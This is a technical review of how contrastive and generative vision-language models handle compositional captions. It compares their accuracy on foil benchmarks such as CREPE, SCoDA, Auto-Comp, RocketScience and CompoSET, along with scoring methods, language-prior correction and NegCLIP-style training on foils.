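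The evidence on the text encoder conflicts. T5 rebuilt only 23.6% of captions like "an orange cat and a brown dog" from CLIP ViT-L/14's vector, while classifiers read colours from the same model's text vectors with 99% to 100% accuracy. But the tasks are very different. A classifier chooses among four or eight colours for a known object, in a fixed sentence pattern it was trained on. T5 has to produce unusual nouns and adjectives in the right order, after training on web captions of another kind. A text vector may well separate "red cube and blue sphere" from its swap and still be too imprecise for open-ended descriptions. The classifiers' result is more relevant to swap foils with common words, and T5's is more relevant to captions in general.

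Image vectors also hold less information than text vectors as the number of objects grows. When Koishigarina and colleagues increased the number of objects from two to ten, accuracy stayed above 80% for text but fell from about 90% to about 60% for images. In a different test, a classifier had to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, which requires binding color to shape because every other object shares one of the two with the target. The classifier was more than 80% accurate with up to 35 objects. CLIP's own score stayed at chance when used to choose between a caption that mentions the red sphere and one that does not.

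Spatial relations seem harder than colours. A linear transformation trained on swapped attributes left CLIP's accuracy on What's Up, a test of spatial relations, at 31%. Training the transformation on half of that test raised accuracy on the other half to 54%, and the same procedure raised accuracy on spatial relations from GQA from 47% to 55%. These gains are much smaller than the gain on colours. A linear map should have recovered more if the vectors held positions as clearly as colours, so part of the loss probably happens inside the encoders, before image and text are compared.

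## What happens as captions carry more parts or new combinations?

Contrastive models lose accuracy on foils both when captions carry more parts and when they combine parts in new ways, although test design accounts for part of each loss. CREPE, from 2022, tests two properties that cognitive scientists associate with compositional understanding. Systematicity is the ability to handle known atoms in combinations not seen in training. For example, a model that has learned "purple" and "couch" from separate captions should also understand "purple couch". Productivity is the ability to handle increasingly complex descriptions, which CREPE measures with captions of 4 to 12 atoms.

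### New combinations of known atoms

Ma and colleagues count a test caption as unseen if their parser found all of its atoms in the model's training captions but not all of its compounds. The accuracy of the split therefore depends on the parser. In a hand check of 20 captions per training set, the parser found 83% of the relations in YFCC-15M but only 40% of those in LAION-400M, where captions often read like strings of keywords.

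If a parser found 40% of relations and missed the rest at random, it would miss every mention of a compound that appears ten times in only 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, of cases, so random misses would matter little for common compounds. But the split looks odd, because LAION-400M has over thirty times as many captions as CC-12M, yet 54% of the test captions count as unseen for LAION and only 29% for CC-12M. Either the parser consistently misses some phrasings, or LAION's captions rarely state how objects relate.

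Ma and colleagues argue that wrongly filed captions make the unseen group easier, so the true effect of novelty is larger than the measured one. If a share *m* of the unseen group is really familiar, then

*measured drop = (1 − m) × true drop*

With *m* at 25%, for example, a measured drop of 12.6 points would correspond to a true drop of 16.8. The table gives Recall@1 on seen and then unseen combinations:

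| Model and training set | Replace foils (chance 20%) | Compound foils (chance 14.3%) | Both (chance 9.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CC-12M | 39.3 → 34.9 | 48.0 → 45.3 | 23.3 → 20.0 |
| ResNet-50, YFCC-15M | 43.4 → 39.5 | 42.1 → 39.8 | 23.4 → 20.1 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 55.3 → 42.8 | 52.3 → 54.8 | 34.3 → 28.0 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 57.2 → 44.9 | 56.0 → 59.0 | 37.0 → 30.8 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 59.1 → 47.9 | 57.1 → 60.8 | 39.4 → 33.8 |

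The LAION models lose 11 to 13 points on replace foils, while the others lose 3 to 5, but the LAION models start from much higher scores. On compound foils, the LAION models do slightly better with unseen combinations. Ma and colleagues suggest that compound foils are easier because they are longer and contain more wrong words.

The LAION drop may come from a different mix of captions rather than from novelty. Ma and colleagues looked at individual items and found that LAION's seen group consists mostly of two-atom captions like "purple couch", while the unseen group has more relations, such as "curtains on the window". Relations are hard for these models regardless of novelty. On SugarCrepe, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scores 22 points lower on replaced relations than on replaced objects, so the mix alone could produce much of the 12-point drop. Ma and colleagues did check that the atoms in both groups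 are about equally common in training, but that does not correct for the mix.

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP models on COCO and Flickr images whose objects had never all appeared together in a training example. An object counted as present in a training example only if the caption mentioned it and an image tagger found it. The models retrieved images with new combinations about as well as images with known ones, and how often the individual objects occurred in training predicted the results well. But a model can find a picture of a dog and a sofa by detecting each object separately, so success here doesn't require binding. The definition of a new combination is also loose, since a five-object scene could count as new even if every pair of its objects had appeared together in training.

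Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that familiarity does matter. They measured how much more often two words share a caption than their separate frequencies predict:

*PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]*

They then generated 200,000 pictures that each combined a target object with a companion, and asked a LAION-trained CLIP to name the target. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. Part of this gap may arise because the image generator draws unusual pairs badly, but there was also a 10-point gap when they pasted a small companion into real photographs. The gap on generated pictures was only slightly smaller in the largest of four models (13.4 points) than in the smallest (14.8 points).

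### Longer captions

CREPE's longer captions each come with five foils of one type, so chance is 16.7%. These are averages over the seven models that Ma and colleagues tested from the same three training sets:

| Atoms in the caption | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace foils | 24.0% | 19.5% | 17.0% | 16.0% | 13.5% |
| Swap foils | 17.5% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 12.9% | 14.4% |
| Negate foils | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% | 21.1% | 21.0% |

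Accuracy on replace foils falls steadily as captions gain atoms and ends slightly below chance. Accuracy on swap foils shows no such steady decline. It starts near chance at four atoms, where there are only 27 captions, and stays below chance from six atoms on. Invalid foils lower the score a perfect model could reach but not the score expected from guessing, so a result below chance means that the models tended to prefer one of the foils.

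The decline on replace foils extends beyond small contrastive models. ALBEF, which also has layers that process image and text together, fell from 38.7% to 24.3%, although its training data included Visual Genome images. The true captions do not get worse with length, since annotators judged 86% to 90% of them faithful at every length from 7 to 12 atoms.

Ordinary retrieval shows the opposite trend, with accuracy rising as captions get longer. With 1,508 captions of other images as distractors, the LAION-trained ViT-L/14 found the right caption for 22.1% of images at four atoms and 40.3% at twelve. A longer caption has more words that set it apart from descriptions of other images. Against replace foils, the same model's accuracy fell from 28.5% to 15.4%, because all the added words appear in the foils too.

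A false addition can even raise a caption's score. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, started from a short true phrase and appended one wrong detail, as in "a brown dog" and "a brown dog under a red sofa". Over 25,606 comparisons on COCO images, a model passed if it scored the short phrase higher:

| Model (chance 50%) | Wrong object or attribute added | Wrong relation added |
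|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 52.9% | 32.9% |
| SigLIP | 56.9% | 38.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | 69.9% | 45.2% |
| NegCLIP | 69.8% | 48.3% |

A bag-of-words model would behave this way. The false relation adds a second object that is often in the picture, and the match for "red sofa" outweighs the wrong "under". A general preference for fuller descriptions would also lower these scores, since the false caption is always longer.

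### The same fact, alone and in a full caption

The decline in CREPE has at least two possible causes. A model may not recognise the atom that the foil changes, or it may recognise it in a short caption and lose track of it in a long one. SCoDA, the 2026 benchmark by Gandhi and colleagues, separates the two by making the same substitution in both settings. For the dog photograph, changing "sofa" to "bench" gives two pairs:

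| | True caption | Foil |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | There is a sofa in the image. | There is a bench in the image. |
| Full caption | a brown dog on a red sofa next to a white cat | a brown dog on a red bench next to a white cat |

To test an attribute, the short caption also names its object ("There is a brown dog"), and to test a relation it names both objects. A caption with *N* atoms produces *N* pairs of each kind. Recognition (*Rec*) is the share of one-fact pairs that the model gets right, and *Comp* is the share of full-caption pairs. The integration gap is the fraction of recognition that the full caption costs:

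*Δ = 1 − Comp / Rec*

Suppose a model correctly answers six of the eight one-fact pairs for the dog photograph and five of the eight full-caption pairs. Then *Rec* is 75%, *Comp* is 62.5%, and the gap is 1 − 0.625/0.75, or 16.7%.

Gandhi and colleagues built the captions from cleaned Visual Genome scene graphs of 4,096 images, combining objects with attributes, objects with relations, or all three. Each longer caption keeps the atoms of the previous one and adds another. The researchers left out ambiguous objects, such as a door in an image with two doors, and rejected any replacement that the image's full scene graph already contained.

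They then deleted items until GPT-2 Large, Vera and a grammar model each scored 48–50%. Before this, Vera preferred the true one-fact caption for about 71% of relation foils. Only 27% to 45% of the questions remained, depending on the kind of caption. On a 1% sample, people did about equally well on single facts (93.8%) and full captions (94.1%).

The table shows the 15 models, averaged over the three kinds of caption. The full-caption column follows from the other two measures.

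| Model | Recognition | Full caption | Gap *Δ* | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 69.5% | 67.9% | 2.28% | 81.0% |
| *Fine-tuned from it:* | | | | |
| NegCLIP | 72.8% | 70.6% | 3.02% | 85.0% |
| CE-CLIP | 72.6% | 69.9% | 3.72% | 87.0% |
| FSC-CLIP | 70.8% | 70.0% | 1.14% | 85.7% |
| CLIC | 70.8% | 71.3% | −0.75% | 84.0% |
| CLIP-CAE | 72.0% | 71.6% | 0.60% | 82.7% |
| MACCO | 70.8% | 70.5% | 0.43% | 84.7% |
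| *Other contrastive models:* | | | | |
| Long-CLIP-B | 71.6% | 70.5% | 1.60% | 84.8% |
| PE-CLIP | 75.7% | 76.5% | −1.02% | 88.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 74.2% | 72.1% | 2.86% | 84.4% |
| *Image and text processed together:* | | | | |
| BLIP | 80.7% | 80.1% | 0.70% | 92.9% |
| *Generative models:* | | | | |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.8% | 89.6% | 0.18% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90.4% | 89.0% | 1.55% | 94.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.4% | 87.9% | 1.71% | 93.9% |
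| Gemma3-12B | 86.1% | 84.6% | 1.75% | 91.3% |

For the generative models, the score is the probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the caption describes. CLIP's SugarCrepe result of 81.0% is higher than the one Hsieh and colleagues got with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 weights under either way of averaging, so it is safest to use that column only to compare models within the table.

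For most models, *Δ* is small compared with the errors on single facts. CLIP is 24 points behind people when verifying one fact, and its accuracy drops another 1.6 points with the full caption. But *Δ* looks smaller than it is because guessing already gives 50%. CLIP's recognition is 19.5 points above chance, and the full caption removes about 8% of that margin.

For most contrastive models, recognition stays fairly stable as captions grow, but accuracy on the full caption declines, most sharply for SigLIP 2 and PE-CLIP. The gap between the two changes little for the generative models and Long-CLIP. On CREPE, however, Gandhi and colleagues found that the generative models had the highest scores and the steepest decline with length, so a stable gap does not guarantee stable accuracy there.

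Results for the six fine-tuned models show why a benchmark average can mislead. All six started as CLIP ViT-B/32 and received extra training meant to improve composition. CE-CLIP, which was trained on hard negatives, has the best SugarCrepe score of the six but the worst accuracy on SCoDA's full captions, while CLIP-CAE has the worst SugarCrepe score and the best accuracy on full captions. The differences on SCoDA are under two points.

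A small gap between short and long captions is weak evidence of binding, though. SCoDA has only replace foils, and the new word names something that isn't in the picture. A bag-of-words model that adds up word scores would get the same score difference, *g(I, sofa) − g(I, bench)*, in both captions, so its gap would be zero. The gap measures how well a model still recognizes a known fact in longer text, but not whether it attaches that fact to the right object.

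The size and even the sign of the gap depend on the scoring rule. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, an anonymous draft on Gandhi's website, describes a predecessor of SCoDA without the text-only balancing. In that version, a model had to get every pair right, and the gap was a difference in points. CE-CLIP's gap on captions with objects and attributes was −20.3 points, which the draft attributes to the model's training. But under this rule, even random guessing scores higher on full captions. With eight atoms, a guesser gets all eight one-fact pairs right in 1/2⁸, or 0.4%, of cases, and ranks the true full caption above its eight foils in 1/9, or 11.1%. In SCoDA, CE-CLIP's gap on captions of this kind is positive, at 1.55%.

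### Which added atoms lower accuracy

Gandhi and colleagues also asked whether it matters what kind of atom makes a caption longer. For this they used 82,200 questions with four foils each, all changing the same kind of atom, so that chance is 20%. People scored 93.3% on a sample. For each kind of foil, they fitted a linear regression:

*accuracy = α + β_O n_O + β_A n_A + β_R n_R*

Here *n_O*, *n_A* and *n_R* are the numbers of objects, attributes and relations in the caption. Each *β* estimates how many points accuracy changes when the caption gains one atom of that kind and the other two counts stay fixed. Self-load is the effect of adding atoms of the kind that the foils change, and cross-load is the effect of adding the others. These are the results for captions with all three kinds, with CLIP ViT-B/32 first and Qwen3-VL-8B second:

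| What the foils change | Per added object | Per added attribute | Per added relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | −3.3 / −1.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | +1.0 / +1.1 |
| Attributes | −1.2 / +0.4 | −4.8 / −5.4 | +0.8 / +1.1 |
| Relations | −0.2 / −1.3 | −0.3 / −1.0 | −1.4 / −0.4 |

When a caption gains two attributes, CLIP's accuracy on attribute foils drops by about 9.6 points, while its accuracy on object foils stays the same. The other models show the same pattern. All 105 self-load estimates, which measure how adding parts of one type affects accuracy on foils of that type, are negative. Every estimate for objects and attributes is statistically significant, as are 21 of the 30 for relations. Relations are less regular, and for some models extra objects hurt accuracy on relation foils more than extra relations do. The steep drop in *Auto-Comp* from two coloured objects to three fits the overall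 pattern, since a third object adds a third colour.

The question format may create part of the self-load. If a caption has one attribute, all four foils must change it, and a model that recognises it can reject all four. If a caption has four attributes, each foil can change a different one, and the model has to recognise all of them. Ignoring lucky guesses, a model that recognises each attribute independently with probability 0.8 would fall from 80% accuracy to 0.8⁴, or 41%, even if the attributes did not interfere with one another. Testing the same atom with the same four foils while the rest of the caption grows would remove this effect.

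The regression is also limited because it describes captions that differ in many ways besides their counts, and it assumes that each extra atom has the same effect. Gandhi and colleagues included only the part of the word count that the atom counts do not explain, which by construction leaves the atom estimates unchanged. An added attribute's estimated effect therefore includes the effect of its extra word, although the near-zero cross-loads suggest that extra words alone do little harm.

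To look for a cause, Gandhi and colleagues examined the text encoders of CLIP, its six fine-tuned variants and Long-CLIP, without using images. They measured the cosine distance between each true caption and its four foils, using captions that contained only objects and attributes, and compared captions with the same number of words. In CLIP, the distance to an attribute foil fell by 9.9% of its initial value for each extra attribute and 6.2% for each extra object. For object foils, it fell by 6.8% for each extra object and 3.2% for each extra attribute. In all eight encoders, the distance fell more when the added atom was the same kind as the one changed in the foil, and the confidence intervals did not overlap in 14 of 16 comparisons. Lo showed that this distance caps the margin between the two captions' scores, so as it shrinks, the most by which the true caption can outscore the foil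 shrinks too.

Kamath and colleagues found a related loss in 2023. They used T5 to reconstruct captions from the embeddings of vision-language text encoders. On average across the encoders, it reconstructed 49% fewer captions with two objects than with one.

Gandhi and colleagues call their text analysis preliminary, and it cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy. The analysis excludes generative models because they do not compress a caption into a single vector, yet Qwen3-VL-8B, a generative model, loses slightly more accuracy per added attribute than CLIP does. The design of the questions or a weakness in how these models process the image could explain this loss.

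## Do generative vision-language models still fall for foils?

Generative vision-language models reject most of the foils that contrastive models accept. They process the caption and image together instead of comparing a separate vector for each, so they can check one against the other in more detail. They still make many mistakes when a caption describes how three objects are arranged in space or when two pictures are almost identical. Their results also depend on how researchers get caption ratings from a model that generates text.

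### Three ways to get a score

One method asks the model about a single caption at a time. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, put the caption *c* into a fixed question about the image *I* and use the probability of the answer "yes" as the score:

*s(I, c) = P("yes" | I, "Does this figure show 'c'? Please answer yes or no.")*

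VQAScore, named after visual question answering, scores a caption by the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the caption describes. Suppose a model gives the true caption of the dog photograph 0.93 and the swap foil 0.81. It would say "yes" to both, but it ranks them correctly and passes the item. Using the probability helps because models tend to agree with whatever the question suggests. When Lin and colleagues asked the generative model LLaVA-1.5 a set of machine-written questions about Winoground's images, it answered "yes" to 80% of those whose correct answer was "no". Some researchers also divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so that other possible answers don't affect the score.

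Another method uses the probability that the model would write the caption, given the image. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper with the same first author, averages the log-probabilities of the caption's tokens, which reduces the effect of caption length.

Finally, researchers can show the model both captions and ask which one fits. This method needs only the model's answer, so it works for closed models that don't reveal their probabilities. Hoehing, Rushe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* that the task is somewhat easier than scoring each caption separately, because the model can compare the options.

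Direct choice has its own bias because some models favour options in a particular position. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the image that matched a caption. It was right 76.5% of the time when the correct image came first and 30.0% when it came second. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second option. Delisle and Perona therefore ask every question twice, once with the options in each order, and average the results.

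The chance level for Winoground's group score depends on the scoring method. It is 6.3% when a model makes four separate choices and 16.7% when it scores each image-caption pair. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) gives the 6.3% figure for models that produce scores, which makes a group score of 10% look like modest success when it is below chance.

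### Why caption likelihood favours plausible text

Suppose a photograph shows people posing in a kitchen, and the foil says that they are cooking. People in kitchens are more often cooking, so a model may find the foil more probable even when it can see that nobody is at the stove. Bayes' rule separates the two influences:

*log P(c | I) = log P(I | c) + log P(c) − log P(I)*

The term *P(I | c)* measures how well the image fits the caption, which is what the test is about. *P(c)* is the caption's probability without any image, and *P(I)* is the same for both captions. Lin and colleagues therefore subtract some of the text's own probability:

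*score = log P(c | I) − α log P(c)*

The number *α* lies between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). *P(c)* is estimated by giving the same model an image of random noise and recording the probability it assigns to the caption. One to three noise images were enough.

The following example uses invented log-probabilities for three captions with the same six words or nearly the same, so length plays no part:

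| Caption | *log P(c \| I)* | *log P(c)* | *α* = 0 | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| people are posing in a kitchen (true) | −10 | −14 | −10 | **−3** | 4 |
| people are cooking in a kitchen (replace foil) | −9 | −11 | **−9** | −3.5 | 2 |
| kitchen people in are a posing (shuffle foil) | −22 | −27 | −22 | −8.5 | **5** |

Without the correction, the more plausible foil scores highest. The true caption scores highest with half the correction, but the scrambled caption does with the full correction, because the subtraction favors improbable captions.

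The same thing happens on real benchmarks. Lin and colleagues tested BLIP, a 2022 model that can also write captions:

| Test | Chance | Noise instead of the image | *α* = 0 | *α* = 1 | Tuned *α* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relation swaps | 50% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 68.1% | 89.1% |
| ARO, attribute swaps | 50% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 87.9% | 95.4% |
| ARO, shuffled COCO captions | 20% | 98.6% | 99.4% | 32.4% | 99.4% |
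| SugarCrepe, replace | 50% | 75.9% | 93.3% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| SugarCrepe, swap | 50% | 77.1% | 91.0% | 85.5% | 92.4% |
| SugarCrepe, add | 50% | 70.9% | 91.0% | 85.9% | 97.4% |

On ARO's relation swaps, BLIP scores only 1.5 points higher with the image than with noise, so its 89.1% is weak evidence that it understands relations. Lin and colleagues conclude that the correction tends to help on tests with realistic foils, such as SugarCrepe. The table supports this only for a partial correction, since the full one lowers SugarCrepe scores by 5 to 10 points. Finding the best *α* also takes labelled examples from the benchmark, so the model gets help in the last column that it doesn't get in the others.

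The correction is easier to justify on paired tests, because a model that prefers one caption regardless of the image will fail on one of the two images. The full correction raised LLaVA-1.5's text score on Winoground from 36.3% to 44.3%. The image score stayed at 37.0% because it compares two images for the same caption, so *P(c)* cancels out.

### One model, four scores on Winoground

LLaVA-1.5 shows how much the scoring method matters. These are its results on Winoground under four methods, from the two papers by Lin and colleagues:

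| How LLaVA-1.5 rates a caption | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model splits the caption into questions, and LLaVA answers them | 21.0% | 16.8% | 15.5% |
| Caption likelihood | 36.3% | 37.0% | 24.8% |
| Caption likelihood, fully corrected | 44.3% | 37.0% | 27.5% |
| Probability of "yes" | 45.5% | 41.3% | 29.8% |

The same model's group score nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Splitting the caption works badly partly because the questions can be nonsense. For a caption about someone talking angrily on the phone while another person sits happily, one question was "is the someone talking angrily?".

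In 2024, Lin and colleagues also trained their own model, CLIP-FlanT5, which reached a group score of 46.0%. Two methods that used OpenAI's GPT-4-Vision reached 34.5% and 36.3%, CLIP reached 7.8%, and people reached 85.5%. LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP-FlanT5 both use an image encoder from CLIP, so the encoder must preserve more about how the parts of a scene relate than CLIP's similarity score uses. Both models use many vectors for parts of the image, while CLIP's score uses a single vector for the whole image.

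Lin and colleagues attribute part of CLIP-FlanT5's lead over LLaVA to its design, which lets the question influence how the model represents the image. But the two systems' language models were also trained differently, so the comparison can't show how much the design contributed. These Winoground scores predate the reasoning models discussed below.

### SugarCrepe is nearly saturated

The four open generative models that Gandhi and colleagues tested all scored between 91% and 95% on SugarCrepe, but so did BLIP, a good model from 2022. SugarCrepe therefore barely distinguishes BLIP from much newer models, and the cues left in the test's wording make the remaining differences hard to interpret.

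### Auto-Comp's harder sets

*Auto-Comp* leaves more room for differences. It tested three open generative models, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-14B, on its generated pictures. The table gives the range across the three, for plain pictures on a white background and for realistic scenes:

| Test | Captions to choose from | Chance | Models, plain | Models, realistic | People, plain | People, realistic |
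|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, two objects, swap | 2 | 50% | 88–90% | 89–90% | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Colours, three objects, swap | 6 | 16.7% | 82–90% | 84–90% | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| Colours, two objects, confusion | 16 | 6.3% | 66–75% | 62–72% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Colours, three objects, confusion | 729 (people: at most 50) | 0.1% | 32–40% | 18–34% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| Positions, two objects, swap | 2 | 50% | 79–83% | 88–89% | 97.5% | 96.0% |
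| Positions, three objects, swap | 6 | 16.7% | 41–55% | 64–75% | 95.5% | 93.5% |

Contrastive models scored 14% to 20% on the three-object colour swaps, which is about chance. The generative models scored more than 80%, so they can keep track of which object has which colour.

The models do much worse on the three-object confusion set, whose foils may repeat objects and colours. *Auto-Comp* treats this as a failure of binding that people don't share, but the comparison is uneven because the models had to rank the true caption above 728 foils, while people saw at most 49.

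A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Gemma scored 37.2% on the plain version, so at least one foil beat the true caption in 62.8% of items. If the 49 foils people saw were a random sample, any particular foil would be missing from it 93% of the time. Gemma would then have scored about 96% under the human conditions, the same as people, if just one foil had beaten the true caption in each failed item, and about 68% if ten had. The published results don't include the number of foils that beat the true caption, so the gap between Gemma and people under the same conditions is unknown.

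The two-object confusion set gives a fairer comparison because models and people chose from the same 16 captions. Models score 23 to 34 points below people on that set, so the gap is real, even if the three-object set exaggerates it.

Some confusion foils don't test binding. If a picture shows a red chair and a blue lamp, the foil "a red chair and a red chair" gives the chair the right colour but is wrong because it leaves out the lamp and counts the chair twice. A model that checks each phrase separately would accept it. Two of the 15 two-object foils and 21 of the 728 three-object foils are of this kind. *Auto-Comp* doesn't break down the generative models' errors or state how it scored these models, so it is hard to know whether they mostly misattach colours, miscount objects, or have trouble with a long list of options.

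The position swaps are stronger evidence of a weakness. Models and people chose from the same six captions, and on plain pictures the models scored 41% to 55% while people scored 95.5%. The models do better on realistic scenes, but the best one is still 19 points behind people.

Accuracy also depends on what the objects are. When *Auto-Comp* replaced household objects with three coloured geometric shapes, the generative models' accuracy on swaps in plain pictures fell to between 37% and 48%. The best contrastive model scored 36%, so most of the generative models' advantage disappeared. But some of the drop may come from shapes that are hard to tell apart in the generated pictures, which the human tests didn't check because they covered only the colour and position sets.

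### Spatial foils and reasoning models

RocketScience, a benchmark that Hoehing and colleagues published in September 2025, also tests spatial relations. Its 482 image-text pairs use new photographs that the researchers took, so the images could not already have been in a model's training data. Both images in a contrasting pair show the same objects in different positions, as in "a chair to the left of a table" and "a table to the left of a chair". In many of the left-right pairs, the second photograph is a mirror image of the first.

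Each model chose between the two captions for each image and between the two images for each caption. The correct option alternates between first and second, so a model that always picks the first option gets a group score of zero. Contrastive models and ordinary generative models performed at chance. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which work through a problem step by step before answering, came close to a perfect score.

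Hoehing and colleagues also tested separately whether models could locate the objects and whether they could work out the relation between them. Working out the relation was the limiting step, which suggests that ordinary models often have the information they need from the image but don't use it properly when they answer immediately. The three generative models in *Auto-Comp* are not reasoning models, so their low scores on positions may reflect how they answer more than what they can see.

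### Pictures that differ in one detail

In October 2026, Delisle and Perona published CompoSET, a test that is still hard for the closed models they tried. They argue that the two images in a Winoground item differ in so many ways that a model can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the caption. For CompoSET, an image generator makes a single change to a crowded scene, such as turning a red metal tin blue, and leaves the rest almost untouched. On average, about 8% of the pixels change, compared with about 97% in Winoground. The benchmark has 1,776 items based on 80 scenes, with 16 kinds of edit, and one author checked every item.

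On CompoSET, all 22 contrastive models had group scores below the 16.7% chance level, with a best of 13.9%. Much of the difficulty lies in binding. Group scores ranged from 17% to 52% when an edit changed one object's colour, but 21 of the 22 models scored 5.8% or less when it swapped the colours of two objects. Some edits that don't involve binding were just as hard. When an edit made an object transparent, none of the 14 models with published scores by edit type scored above 2.3%. A low overall score can therefore also mean that a model misses small visual details.

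Delisle and Perona tested closed generative models on 200 items by direct choice:

| Model | Group score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% |

Sonnet's score, which has a standard error of about 3.5 points, is about three times that of the best contrastive model. The other two models look no better than contrastive models, but chance is only 6.3% under direct choice, so 12% or 13% may be better than guessing.

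All three models are older than the strongest closed models of late 2026, so the results don't show how well the best current models would do. It is also unclear what a perfect score would require, because Delisle and Perona did not measure how often a second person would agree with their labels.

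## Does training on foils teach composition?

Training on foils adds rearranged captions, which ordinary training batches almost never contain. It makes contrastive models much better at rejecting similar foils. The gain is smaller on foils written in another way, and some of it disappears when the test adds a true caption in different words.

### How NegCLIP works

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried this in 2022. They took OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32, continued its training on COCO for five epochs with foils in every batch, and called the result NegCLIP. The procedure has four steps:

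1. A program writes foils by exchanging two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases in a caption. A caption can have up to five foils, and training uses a random one in each epoch.
2. The program adds similar images to the batch. For each image, it picks one of the three that CLIP rates as most similar, along with that image's caption and foil.
3. The model computes the similarity of each of the *N* images to the *N* true captions and the *N* foils. This gives a matrix of *N* rows and 2*N* columns.
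4. Training raises the score of the matching pair in every row, and in every column that belongs to a true caption. The foils' columns have no loss, because a foil has no matching image.

With two images, the matrix looks like this:

| | a brown dog and a white cat | a black horse in a green field | a white dog and a brown cat | a green horse in a black field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
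| Horse photograph | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Column loss? | yes | yes | no | no |

The loss for the row of image *i* is the usual one with extra terms in the denominator:

*Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / ( Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) + Σⱼ exp(s⁻ᵢⱼ / τ) ) ]*

Here *s⁻ᵢⱼ* is the similarity of image *i* to the foil of caption *j*.

Foils are always wrong answers during training, so lowering a foil's score for every image always reduces the loss. Lowering a true caption's score for every image doesn't help, because the caption is the right answer for one of them. The model can lower a foil's score by comparing the foil with the image, or by learning what foils look like and scoring them low whatever the image shows.

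The procedure also doesn't check whether a foil is false, so training lowers the scores of captions that are still true, such as those with the nouns swapped around "next to".

### The gains on ARO

Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that NegCLIP raised accuracy on relation swaps from 63% to 81% and on shuffled COCO captions from 46% to 86%. These two gains have different starting points. The 63% belongs to a control model that they fine-tuned on COCO without foils or added images, while the 46% belongs to the original CLIP:

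| ARO test | Chance | CLIP | Fine-tuned without foils | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation swaps | 50% | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| Attribute swaps | 50% | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| Shuffled COCO captions | 20% | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| Shuffled Flickr30k captions | 20% | 59% | 50% | 91% |

Compared with the control, training on foils added 18 points on relations, 6 on attributes and 50 on COCO order. The gain was smallest on attribute swaps, where a caption's plausibility helps least in identifying the correct one. GPT-2 beats NegCLIP on all four tests without seeing the image, so a model could reach NegCLIP's scores by learning which sentences sound plausible.

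The results for single relations support the same conclusion. NegCLIP chose the true caption on 99% of the items about wearing, up from CLIP's 47%, but the control reached 88%. NegCLIP scored higher than CLIP on "in front of" (75% versus 54%) but lower on "behind" (29% versus 56%). Flava scored almost the same as NegCLIP on these two relations, which again suggests a fixed preference for which object comes first. NegCLIP scored 50% on both "left" and "right", so its average accuracy over spatial items was only 55%.

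### Foils of another make

In 2023, Hsieh and colleagues tested whether such gains carry over to better-written foils. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on COCO with CREPE's rule-made replace, swap or negate foils. They then tested each model on rule-made foils and on SugarCrepe, whose foils ChatGPT wrote:

| Training | Rule-made replace | Rule-made swap | Rule-made negate | SugarCrepe replace | SugarCrepe swap | SugarCrepe add |
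|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 75.7% | 71.6% | 76.9% | 80.8% | 63.3% | 75.1% |
| COCO without foils | 77.1% | 68.8% | 61.2% | 84.8% | 70.8% | 85.6% |
| COCO with replace foils | 94.5% | 90.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% | 74.9% | 90.2% |
| COCO with swap foils | 82.9% | 94.5% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| COCO with negate foils | 77.2% | 68.9% | 99.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 85.8% |
| People | 95.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

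Training on replace foils closed 96% of the gap between the control and people on rule-made replace foils, but only 25% of the gap on SugarCrepe's replace foils. For swap foils, the figures were 82% and 19%. Poor transfer is clearest with negate foils. A model trained on them rejects negated captions as well as people do but is no better at anything else, as we would expect if it had learned to give lower scores to captions containing "no" or "not".

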